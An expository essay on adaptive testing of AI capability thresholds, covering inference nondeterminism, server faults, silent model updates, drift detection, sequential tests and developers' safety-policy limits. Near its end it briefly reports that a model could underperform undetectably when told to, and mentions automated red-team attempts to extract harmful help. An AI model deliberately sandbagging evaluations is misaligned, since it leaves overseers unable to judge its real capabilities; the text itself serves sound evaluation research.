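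Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 outputs were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

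A marker would probably accept either birthplace. Rounding can change the wording of an answer without changing whether it is right, and there is no obvious reason for it to favour wrong answers. Reasoning models are more exposed, because a tiny difference early on can send their reasoning down another path and affect accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports this effect, and also that the number and version of the chips matter, as does batch size. In a staircase, rounding that varies from trial to trial acts like ordinary randomness in the answers. Changing the chips between two runs is a bigger concern, because it affects every trial in the second run.

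### Faults on the server

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. InfoQ (2025) reports that this looked like normal variation at first but came from three separate infrastructure bugs. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September.

One of the bugs sent some requests to the wrong type of server and, according to Anthropic's postmortem, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too. This matters a great deal for a short test because the fault can affect a whole run. Suppose a fault lowers the threshold by two doublings and affects 16% of trials. If those trials are spread at random, every run comes out roughly 0.2 to 0.3 doublings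 too low. If the fault affects whole runs, 84% of them are correct and the rest are two doublings too low, and the faulty runs can't be identified from their answers.

The same fault was far rarer on other companies' cloud platforms. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. Evaluators should therefore record the platform as well as the model.

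Platforms can also differ permanently in how they serve the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's open Llama models, and found that 11 produced text detectably different from that of Meta's released weights. A few differed more from the original than a different language model would have. Providers may compress a model to save money, add a hidden watermark to its text or implement some settings incorrectly.

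### Settings and time limits

Evaluators can cause drift themselves by changing a model's settings. On Wasif and colleagues' eye charts, switching from Fast to Thinking mode made Grok far more accurate and GPT slightly less accurate. A company could shift a model's threshold by changing the default reasoning effort, even if the weights stay the same.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, can do the same. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, it averages 67% with normal sampling. Under greedy decoding it scores 75%, because it passes every question on which its chance is above one half.

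Time limits can also affect scores. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 short tests on a range of models, most of them daily, and counts any answer that takes more than five minutes as a failure. Kimi K2.6 ran out of time on 8% of tasks. If a busy server makes a model slower, its score will fall even though its answers are no worse.

### New weights under an old name

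The best-known early case is a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite. It found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gives about 50% accuracy, so a staircase test on this task would have found a threshold in March but not in June.

On 29 July 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it had altered GPT-5.6 Sol since releasing it that month, though the name stayed the same. GardenBench was in a trial run at the time and recorded a slight fall in the model's score from 26 to 27 July, which Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest the alteration may explain. The fall is weak evidence for this because the model's score on 26 July, almost 75%, was its best of the trial, and the score after an unusually high one tends to be lower by chance alone.

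### A threshold that moves from 5 to 6

Suppose a company replaces a model with a better version halfway through a test, and the threshold rises from 5 to 6. Both before and after the change, the probability of success follows a logistic curve with a slope of 2.

| Method | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|
| Likelihood rule that pools all trials, as in FrACT | Near 5.5 |
| Up-down staircase, average of the last reversals | Near 6 |
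| Up-down staircase, average of all reversals | Near 5.5 |
| Fixed battery in shuffled order | 5.5, with a slope of 1.75 instead of 2 |

The likelihood rule adjusts slowly because it weights old and new answers equally. To get within 0.1 of the new threshold, it would need roughly ten times as many trials after the change as before it. An up-down staircase adjusts faster because it stores only its current level. The new version passes 88% of items at level 5, so with steps of half a unit the staircase usually reaches level 6 within about six trials.

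The shuffled battery gives each version a fair mixture of items, and the fitted curve blends the two versions' curves and is flatter than either. If a battery centred on 5.5 runs from easy to hard, the old version gets the easy half and the new version the hard half, and the fitted slope drops to 1.35. If the battery runs from hard to easy, the slope rises to about 3.1, which would make the model look far more consistent than it is.

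A threshold of 5.5 describes neither version and doesn't show that the model changed, but the results of individual trials can reveal the change. In a 40-trial run of the likelihood rule, the new version would pass about 16 of the last 20 items, instead of the expected 10 or so. Evaluators should therefore keep the time and result of every trial and compare the first half of a run with the second.

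### Checking whether the model is the same

Another approach is to test for a change directly, without measuring ability. Gao and colleagues collect completions of the same prompts at two different times, or from a provider and the original weights. They count how often two completions have the same token in the same position, within each set and between the sets. If completions match more often within sets than between them, by more than chance would explain, the two sets probably come from different models.

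With 25 prompts and an average of ten completions each, this test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Each check of a commercial service cost less than a dollar. The test also detected fine-tuning (further training) more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. It could detect fine-tuning on computer code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, so a change aimed at one skill can affect the model's output on other tasks.

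*You've Changed* (2025) compares text samples from different dates using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test, and proposes that developers share samples through community observatories. More sensitive checks use the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that these probabilities reveal even a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the services reachable on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, provided them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames the problem as keeping false alarms and missed changes low at the lowest possible cost.

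A single step of fine-tuning is unlikely to move a threshold noticeably, so a positive result is only a reason to measure again. These checks are most useful when run before and after a staircase. If they find no change, the evaluator has better grounds for pooling the trials, but if they do find one, the trials before and after the change belong in separate estimates. Gao and colleagues note that their test can also compare answers only by whether they are correct. It then measures a difference in accuracy, but it is less sensitive because it ignores the rest of the text.

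### How large must a difference be?

If two threshold estimates each have a standard error of s, their difference has a standard error of √2 × s. When nothing has changed, 95% of differences will be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.8s. (Bach's limits of agreement are the same quantity, measured instead of calculated.) A real change must be about 4s to have an 80% chance of producing a measured difference larger than 2.8s.

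An adaptive test with a standard error of a quarter of a doubling can therefore confirm a difference of 0.7 doublings and will usually detect a change of one doubling. METR's published horizons are much less precise. The upper bound of Claude Opus 4.6's confidence interval is 11 times the lower bound. If two models both had intervals that wide, their horizons would have to differ by a factor of more than five for the difference to be confirmed.

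The rule depends on an accurate value of s. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If s is understated by that much, the correct value of 2.8s is between 4.7 and 7 times the reported standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument* addresses this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Any difference between them is noise, including noise from rounding and servers.

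Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Comparing 16 models with the day before, every day for a month, makes 480 comparisons, and at the 95% level about 24 of them will be false alarms. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm in the month below 5% requires a cutoff of about 5.5s. Leaderboards have the same problem. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after a correction for the 36 possible pairs.

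In GardenBench's daily runs over two weeks in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, and they swapped places from day to day. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues read these swaps as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release. But with about 100 tests, one day's score has a standard error of roughly 4 points if each day's tests are treated as a new sample. Repeating the same tests makes the day-to-day noise smaller than that, but two models one point apart should still swap places often. Running the whole set twice within an hour would show how much of the movement is noise.

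The threshold may have changed even if the two estimates differ by less than 2.8s. If s is a quarter of a doubling and the estimates differ by 0.1 doublings, the true change could be anything from −0.6 to +0.8 doublings. To conclude that a model is effectively unchanged, the evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a change would matter, then show that every change in the interval is smaller than that.

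### The case for a fixed battery

When two versions answer the same items, the evaluator can compare them item by item. This is the strongest argument for a fixed battery. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × r)

where r is the correlation between the two versions' scores on individual items. If the items are separate samples, r is zero. If both versions find the same items hard, r is positive and the error shrinks. When both scores have the same standard error, a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of items needed, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth.

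Suppose the old version of a model passes 50 of 100 items and the new one passes 58. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, the 8-point difference has a standard error of 7 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose both versions are tested on the same items, and the new one passes 10 that the old one failed and fails 2 that the old one passed. The other 88 items gave the same result both times, so only these 12 help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen only about 4% of the time.

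Part of the remaining noise comes from randomness in the answers, which the evaluator can reduce by asking each question several times. For a benchmark of 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 points with one answer per question and 1 to 2 points after averaging many answers to each.

Pairing helps a threshold test most when the difficulty scale is poor, which is also when adaptive selection saves the fewest trials. A fitted psychometric function already accounts for some items being harder than others, so pairing removes only the differences that the scale misses, such as a task that happens to suit the family of models being tested. Few such differences remain when items are exchangeable, like FrACT's rings, but many remain with METR's tasks, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty.

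Two adaptive runs may have few items in common. In ATLAS, for example, pairs of models shared less than a quarter of their items on average. An evaluator who wanted a paired comparison would have to throw away most of the responses from both runs.

### Pairing adaptive tests

A simple remedy is to give the new version the same items that the old version got in its adaptive run. These items form a short fixed test. Most of them are near the old threshold, so they remain informative as long as the new threshold is not too far away. With a slope of 2, an item one doubling from the threshold carries 42% as much information as one at the threshold, and an item two doublings away carries only 7%. If the new version passes nearly everything, the evaluator can continue with a normal staircase from there.

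The comparison is cleaner if the old version is still available, because the evaluator can then alternate between the versions item by item, so that a busy hour or a change in the marking program affects both. If the evaluator compares the new version with last month's results instead, a server fault on either date would look like a difference between the versions.

Pinned versions, model names whose underlying model a company promises not to change, help keep the old version available. But *Log Probability Tracking* points out that providers may still replace the software and hardware behind a service, or modify the model to block newly discovered ways around its safeguards. Companies also eventually withdraw old versions, so the evaluator needs to compare the old and new versions while both are available.

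The zero point of an IRT scale is arbitrary, and evaluators often set it at the average ability of the models used for calibration. If they recalibrate the item bank a year later on stronger models, zero stands for a higher ability. When two tests can't be identical, test makers have long included some anchor items that appear in both. Suppose three anchor items had difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 in the old calibration and have −0.4, 0.6 and 1.6 in the new one. The scale has shifted by 0.4, so the evaluator adds 0.4 to every new ability before comparing it with an old one.

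The shifts of real anchors never match this closely. If they have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average shift across ten anchors has a standard error of about 0.1, and that error affects every comparison between the two periods. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) repeats the link for many plausible sets of item values, so that the final ability estimates reflect the uncertainty. It also gives more weight to anchors that more models have answered.

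Anchors stop working as models improve, because an item that every model passes can't link one run to another. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), an item qualifies as an anchor only if at least one model in a reference group passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. When a new model is outside that group's range, the method generates new items near the model's limit and links them to the existing scale. If anchors leak into the training data, new models will also do better on them than on other items, and the link will be wrong for the whole item bank.

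A test that generates its own items, such as a memory test that varies the number of keys, needs no anchors to fix its scale. If the generator has not changed, 46 keys means the same this year as it did last year.

### Modelling a threshold that moves

Psychologists who study perceptual learning, the improvement of the senses with practice, expect thresholds to change, but they have mostly measured them with staircases. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the performance of the staircase and quick Change Detection methods* (2019), point out that a typical block of 60 to 80 trials yields a single threshold, which assumes the threshold stayed constant during the block. *Assessing the functions underlying learning using by-trial and by-participant models* adds that researchers then fit a learning curve to these block thresholds as if they contained no error.

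The alternative in Zhang and colleagues' study, called quick Change Detection, makes the threshold a function of the trial number n:

T(n) = k × e^(−n/c) + a

Here a is the final threshold, k is the total improvement and c sets how quickly it happens. After each answer, the program updates the probability of every combination of the three values, then chooses the next stimulus to give the most information about them. The approach resembles Psi, but it estimates a learning curve instead of a fixed threshold.

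In simulations, learners' thresholds started at 0.358 and fell to a quarter of that. For the fastest learner, the staircase's estimates of the starting threshold averaged 0.847, with a standard deviation of 1.608, while the new method's averaged 0.344, with a standard deviation of 0.041. Across the whole curve, threshold estimates typically varied by about 11% with the best staircase and about 4% with the new method, after it had re-estimated each point using all the trials. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the simulated learners followed exactly the kind of curve it assumes.

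Zhang and colleagues also rescored the staircases' trials with the new method's statistical model, which made the estimates much better. Much of the weakness therefore came from averaging the reversals, not from where the staircase had placed its trials. An evaluator who has kept the individual results of old staircases can reanalyse them the same way.

A new model version calls for a different curve, since the threshold jumps instead of sliding. Doll and colleagues allowed for steady drift by adding time to the formula for the log-odds of success:

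log-odds = b₀ + b₁x + b₂T

For a version change, T can be 0 before the change and 1 after it, so that the absolute value of b₂/b₁ gives the size of the jump along the scale. With a slope of 2 and 20 well-placed trials on each side, the jump has a standard error of about 0.32. A rise from 5 to 6 would then be easy to detect if the evaluator knew when the change happened. Searching the whole record for the most likely moment requires a stricter cutoff, because testing more moments makes it more likely that an apparent jump will occur by chance.

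### Short tests, repeated often

AI systems are unstable, which is another argument for adaptive testing. A long battery measures the model only as it was on the day of the run, and evaluators can't afford to repeat an expensive one often. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a set of nine agent benchmarks that cost $40,000 to run once on nine models. Their own tests cost about $50 a day, so $40,000 would pay for more than two years of daily results.

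Repeating a short test instead of running one long one loses little precision if the model turns out to be stable. In the steep example, 16 well-placed trials give a standard error of a quarter of a doubling. Thirty daily runs contain 480 trials, and their average has a standard error of about 0.05 doublings, the same as a single test of 480 trials. Each run can start from the previous day's threshold instead of using a few trials to find the right level. If the model changes on the eleventh day, the evaluator can compare the ten earlier runs with the later ones. With a single long test on the first of each month, the evaluator could not detect the change until the next month's test.

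With daily runs, the evaluator can also compare a new result with the average of the last 30 days. That average has very little error, so the new result needs to differ from it by only about 2s, instead of the 2.8s needed when comparing one day with the next. To limit false alarms, the evaluator could wait for a difference of 3s, which chance produces about once a year for each model. That rule would catch a shift of one doubling on the first day about 83% of the time. It would be impractical on a shallow scale, because with a slope of 0.5 the same precision takes 256 trials a day.

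A short fixed battery can also run daily, as GardenBench does, but many of its items may provide little information. Claude Fable 5 passed all the tests on identifying birds and countries and almost none of those about books. Together, these 30 of the roughly 100 tests could detect only a large change in the model. A staircase would replace them with items near the model's limit. Spagliardi and colleagues see adaptive selection as a way to test safety more often and more cheaply throughout a model's development.

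Evaluators who keep a fixed battery can also run only part of it and estimate the full score. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) does this by combining an agent's past results on each question with a partial new run. Software developers can often select the tests that exercise the code they have changed, but evaluators can't tell from a change to an agent which questions it will affect. The study covers one organisation's benchmark and does not measure how often the method would miss a real decline.

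Easy items detect random failures better than a staircase does. Suppose a server fault spoils 10% of answers, regardless of difficulty. With a slope of 2, this lowers the 50% threshold by only 0.11 doublings, which is too small for a 16-trial run to detect. But in a set of 30 items that the model normally passes every time, the fault would cause three failures on average, with a 96% chance of at least one. These items can all run at once, so a daily check could send them alongside the staircase without taking longer.

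## Can a staircase show whether a model has crossed a limit set in a safety policy?

A staircase estimates a threshold in the psychophysical sense, which is the difficulty at which a subject succeeds at a chosen rate. AI developers also use "capability threshold" for a level of dangerous ability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. A staircase can help show whether a model has reached that level only if someone has tied the level to a difficulty scale or a success rate.

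### How developers write their limits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one limit at AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its Critical Capability Levels as the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route.

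OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

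These limits are written as descriptions, so people have to judge whether a model fits them. OpenAI's wording has no number for "many" and no measure of how hardened a system is. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a limit. Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Anthropic's limit for automated AI research comes closest to being numerical. A model crosses this limit if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts the limit as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81. No test of a single model could measure this speedup, because it depends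 on how fast successive models improve.

Even METR, which publishes time horizons, uses other evidence for this limit. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on one machine learning task, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, and an interview with a researcher.

### How OpenAI decided about GPT-6 Astra

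GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and that it was tightening security. It confirmed the classification by 1 September and published the system card, a report on the model's safety tests, two days later.

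OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The benchmark therefore could not show how far Astra's threshold lay beyond the hardest item. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the items in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this set than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

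Experts then set Astra to work on a hardened browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. One attack ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a web page file.

A staircase would have added little to this decision. The limit concerns what the model can do, and a working attack on a hardened browser shows that more directly than a threshold on a scale of exploit difficulty. A staircase would have been more useful if Astra had failed, because evaluators would then have wanted to know how close it came to succeeding.

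### Which side of the limit?

Suppose a developer did write a limit as a success rate, so that extra safeguards apply to any model that succeeds on at least 80% of a defined class of tasks. The developer then only needs to know whether the model is above or below the limit. A staircase would run most of its trials at other difficulties to find the 50% point. A sequential test instead draws a new item from the defined class for every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

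Abraham Wald published the standard method in 1945, for quality control. The evaluator picks two success rates to tell apart, such as 50% (comfortably below the limit) and 80%. A success is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as probable at the higher rate, and a failure is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as probable. Starting at 1, the evaluator multiplies by 1.6 after each success and by 0.4 after each failure. For a 5% chance of error each way, the test ends in favour of 80% when the product reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, or in favour of 50% when it falls to 1/19.

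Wald's formula for the average length divides the expected final logarithm by the average change per trial:

if the true rate is 80%: 0.9 ln 19 / (0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4) = 2.65 / 0.193 = 13.7 trials

if the true rate is 50%: 0.9 ln 19 / −(0.5 ln 1.6 + 0.5 ln 0.4) = 2.65 / 0.223 = 11.9 trials

A fixed sample needs about 25 trials for the same error rates, with a pass mark of 17.

The formula is slightly optimistic because the product usually overshoots the boundary. On a logarithmic scale, a failure counts almost exactly twice as much as a success, so an evaluator can run nearly the same test by hand by adding one point for each success, subtracting two for each failure, and stopping at +7 or at −7 or below. The table gives exact results for this version.

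| True success rate | Average trials | Chance of the verdict "80%" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 14 | 3% |
| 67% | 26 | 51% |
| 80% | 16 | 96% |
| 95% | 8 | over 99.9% |

The test is quickest when the model is far from the limit, where a staircase would waste the most effort locating a threshold that nobody needs. It is slowest when the model's rate is halfway between the two rates. It then takes as long as the fixed sample and is equally likely to reach either verdict. An evaluator can set a maximum length and, if the test is still undecided at that point, treat the model as having crossed the limit.

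Missing a dangerous model is usually worse than adding safeguards to a harmless one, so a developer might accept a 10% chance of a false alarm to keep the chance of a miss at 1%. By Wald's formula, the test would then take about 12 trials to flag a model at 80% and about 17 to clear one at 50%.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

*Knowing When to Stop*, from the UK AI Security Institute, uses different stopping rules. Its program, optstop, ends a test when the 97% credible interval for the success rate (the range that contains the rate with 97% probability, according to the fitted model) is narrower than 5 percentage points. It also ends the test if the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

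The institute tried this on nine evaluations of about 200 items, with ten attempts at each item. It ran all the trials and then worked out where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%, and by 81% on average. It would have changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. The bias from stopping early was close to zero when pooled over all nine evaluations, though three were inconclusive on their own.

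Savings averaged 73% for pass-or-fail scores and 95% for continuous ones, which carry more information per trial. The savings also depend on how many attempts per item the evaluation started with. Ten is generous, and an evaluation with fewer would have less to cut.

Wald's test limits how often the evaluator reaches the wrong verdict, whereas optstop controls only the interval's width. In simulations of pass-or-fail tests, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. A developer who finds the whole interval just below a policy limit should therefore treat the result as close. Similarly, Bach gave FrACT a fixed length because a lucky streak can make a short run look precise.

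Optstop can't simply be added to a staircase because it assumes that the trials within a group are exchangeable. The paper warns that adaptive item selection or drift in the model could invalidate Optstop's stopping decisions.

### When one success in twenty is enough

Trials at the 50% point give the most information about where that point is, but a low success rate can still be dangerous. Someone attacking a computer system can often see at once whether an attempt worked, and try again if it didn't. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64% in 20 attempts and 95% in 60. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that applies the same reasoning to safeguards. An attacking program gets several attempts to extract harmful help, and the model passes only if it resists all of them.

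Measuring a 5% threshold takes many more trials than measuring a 50% threshold. The information in a trial is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of success. This is 0.25 at 50% success and 0.0475 at 5%, about a fifth as much. With a slope of 2 per doubling, a standard error of a quarter of a doubling takes about 84 well-placed trials at 5%, compared with 16 at 50%. To target 5%, Kaernbach's weighted rule would raise the difficulty by 19 steps after a success and lower it by one after a failure. Even at the difficulty where the model succeeds 5% of the time, a run of 20 trials would have a 36% chance of containing no successes.

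Calculating the 5% point from the 50% point and the slope takes less testing than measuring it directly, but the result depends heavily on the slope. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 5% horizon is about 1,760 hours on METR's original curve and about 280 hours if all models share one slope. METR's suite has no tasks near either length.

If the model never succeeds, an evaluator needs 59 trials to conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 5%, and 299 to conclude that it is below 1%. Wald's sequential test takes about 110 trials on average to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 5% when the true rate is 1%, compared with about 180 for a fixed sample. Even if the model fails every trial, the test needs 72 trials to conclude that the rate is 1% rather than 5%.

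Optstop has a safeguard for such cases. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the test runs longer. But this default would not cover a success rate of 5%, which the paper gives as an example of an ability that early stopping could miss.

### Better tools, higher thresholds

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into bringing out its full ability with prompts, tools, software and computing time. Google DeepMind notes that others may put far more effort into elicitation than the developer did when assessing the risk, so it tries to test models with the kinds of tools and extra computing that a real system might have. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect others to try much harder than it does, and where it also considers how much its models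 speed up its own work.

Apart from random error and illegitimate successes, any measured threshold is a lower bound on what the model could do with a better setup. Suppose better tools add 2 to the log-odds of success at every difficulty. The threshold then rises by one doubling of difficulty if the slope is 2 log-odds per doubling, and by four doublings if the slope is 0.5. The confidence interval from the first setup does not account for this increase, because it covers only chance variation between trials. Running more trials would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be too low.

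OpenAI's published results for Astra come from a version with access for advanced security work, because the ordinary version has stricter safeguards. A staircase on the ordinary version would have partly measured how often it refuses. Deliberate underperformance also lowers the measured threshold, and OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to.

An evaluator can check how loose the bound is by repeating a short staircase with two and then four times the computing budget. If the measured threshold is still rising at the largest budget, the model's real threshold is probably higher.

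### Quick checks during training

Adaptive tests fit best between full assessments. When Google DeepMind finishes a round of later-stage training, it checks whether the model has become much more capable, and may run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It also sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels so that it has warning before a model reaches one.

If the alert is a point on a difficulty scale, the evaluator can calculate how far below the limit it should be. Suppose a model's threshold rises by at most one doubling between checks, and each check has a standard error of a quarter of a doubling. For a 95% chance of an alert at the last check before the model crosses the limit, the alert has to be 1 + 1.64 × 0.25 = 1.4 doublings below the limit. With a slope of 0.5, the same 16 trials have a standard error of a whole doubling, and the gap grows to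 2.6 doublings. More frequent checks allow a smaller gap, because the model has less time to improve between them.

A false alarm at this stage only brings forward a fuller assessment, so the check can be rougher than one used to decide whether to release a model.

### Several dangers, and outsiders who need to check

A policy limit often covers many routes to harm, and a model may be dangerous on just one of them. OpenAI could learn little about attacks on an operating system from the 20 flaws in V8, so it needed experts as well. A single staircase across all kinds of attack would average over these differences. Early stopping can also leave dangers untested. In the most extreme case in *Knowing When to Stop*, optstop ended after 54 of 2,000 trials, so at least 146 of the 200 items were never tested.

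Separate sequential tests for ten routes would take about 140 trials if the model had a 50% success rate on each. But with a 5% false alarm rate per test, a model that was safe on all ten routes would have a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

Outsiders must also be able to check the decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, criticises it for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Anthropic's decisions about its limit for new chemical and biological weapons raise the same problem. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this limit, but called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the decision on the next version rested mostly on red-teaming, in which experts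 work with the model and assess the help it gives. An outsider would need similar experts and access to repeat the red-teaming.

An automated sequential test would be easier to repeat, but a developer could rerun it until the model passed. If each run has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, five independent runs have a 23% chance of clearing it at least once. Auditors would therefore need to know the stopping rule and maximum length in advance, and to see a record of every run and trial afterward.

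A fixed battery is easier to audit because everyone knows which items the model should have received. It also works better when the policy changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated limits for AI research and new weapons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same month, announces plans to revise the company's own framework. If a developer lowers a limit from 80% to 60%, it can compare the results of a long fixed battery with the new figure, but a 14-trial test designed to tell 50% from 80% would be too short to show whether the model is above 60%.
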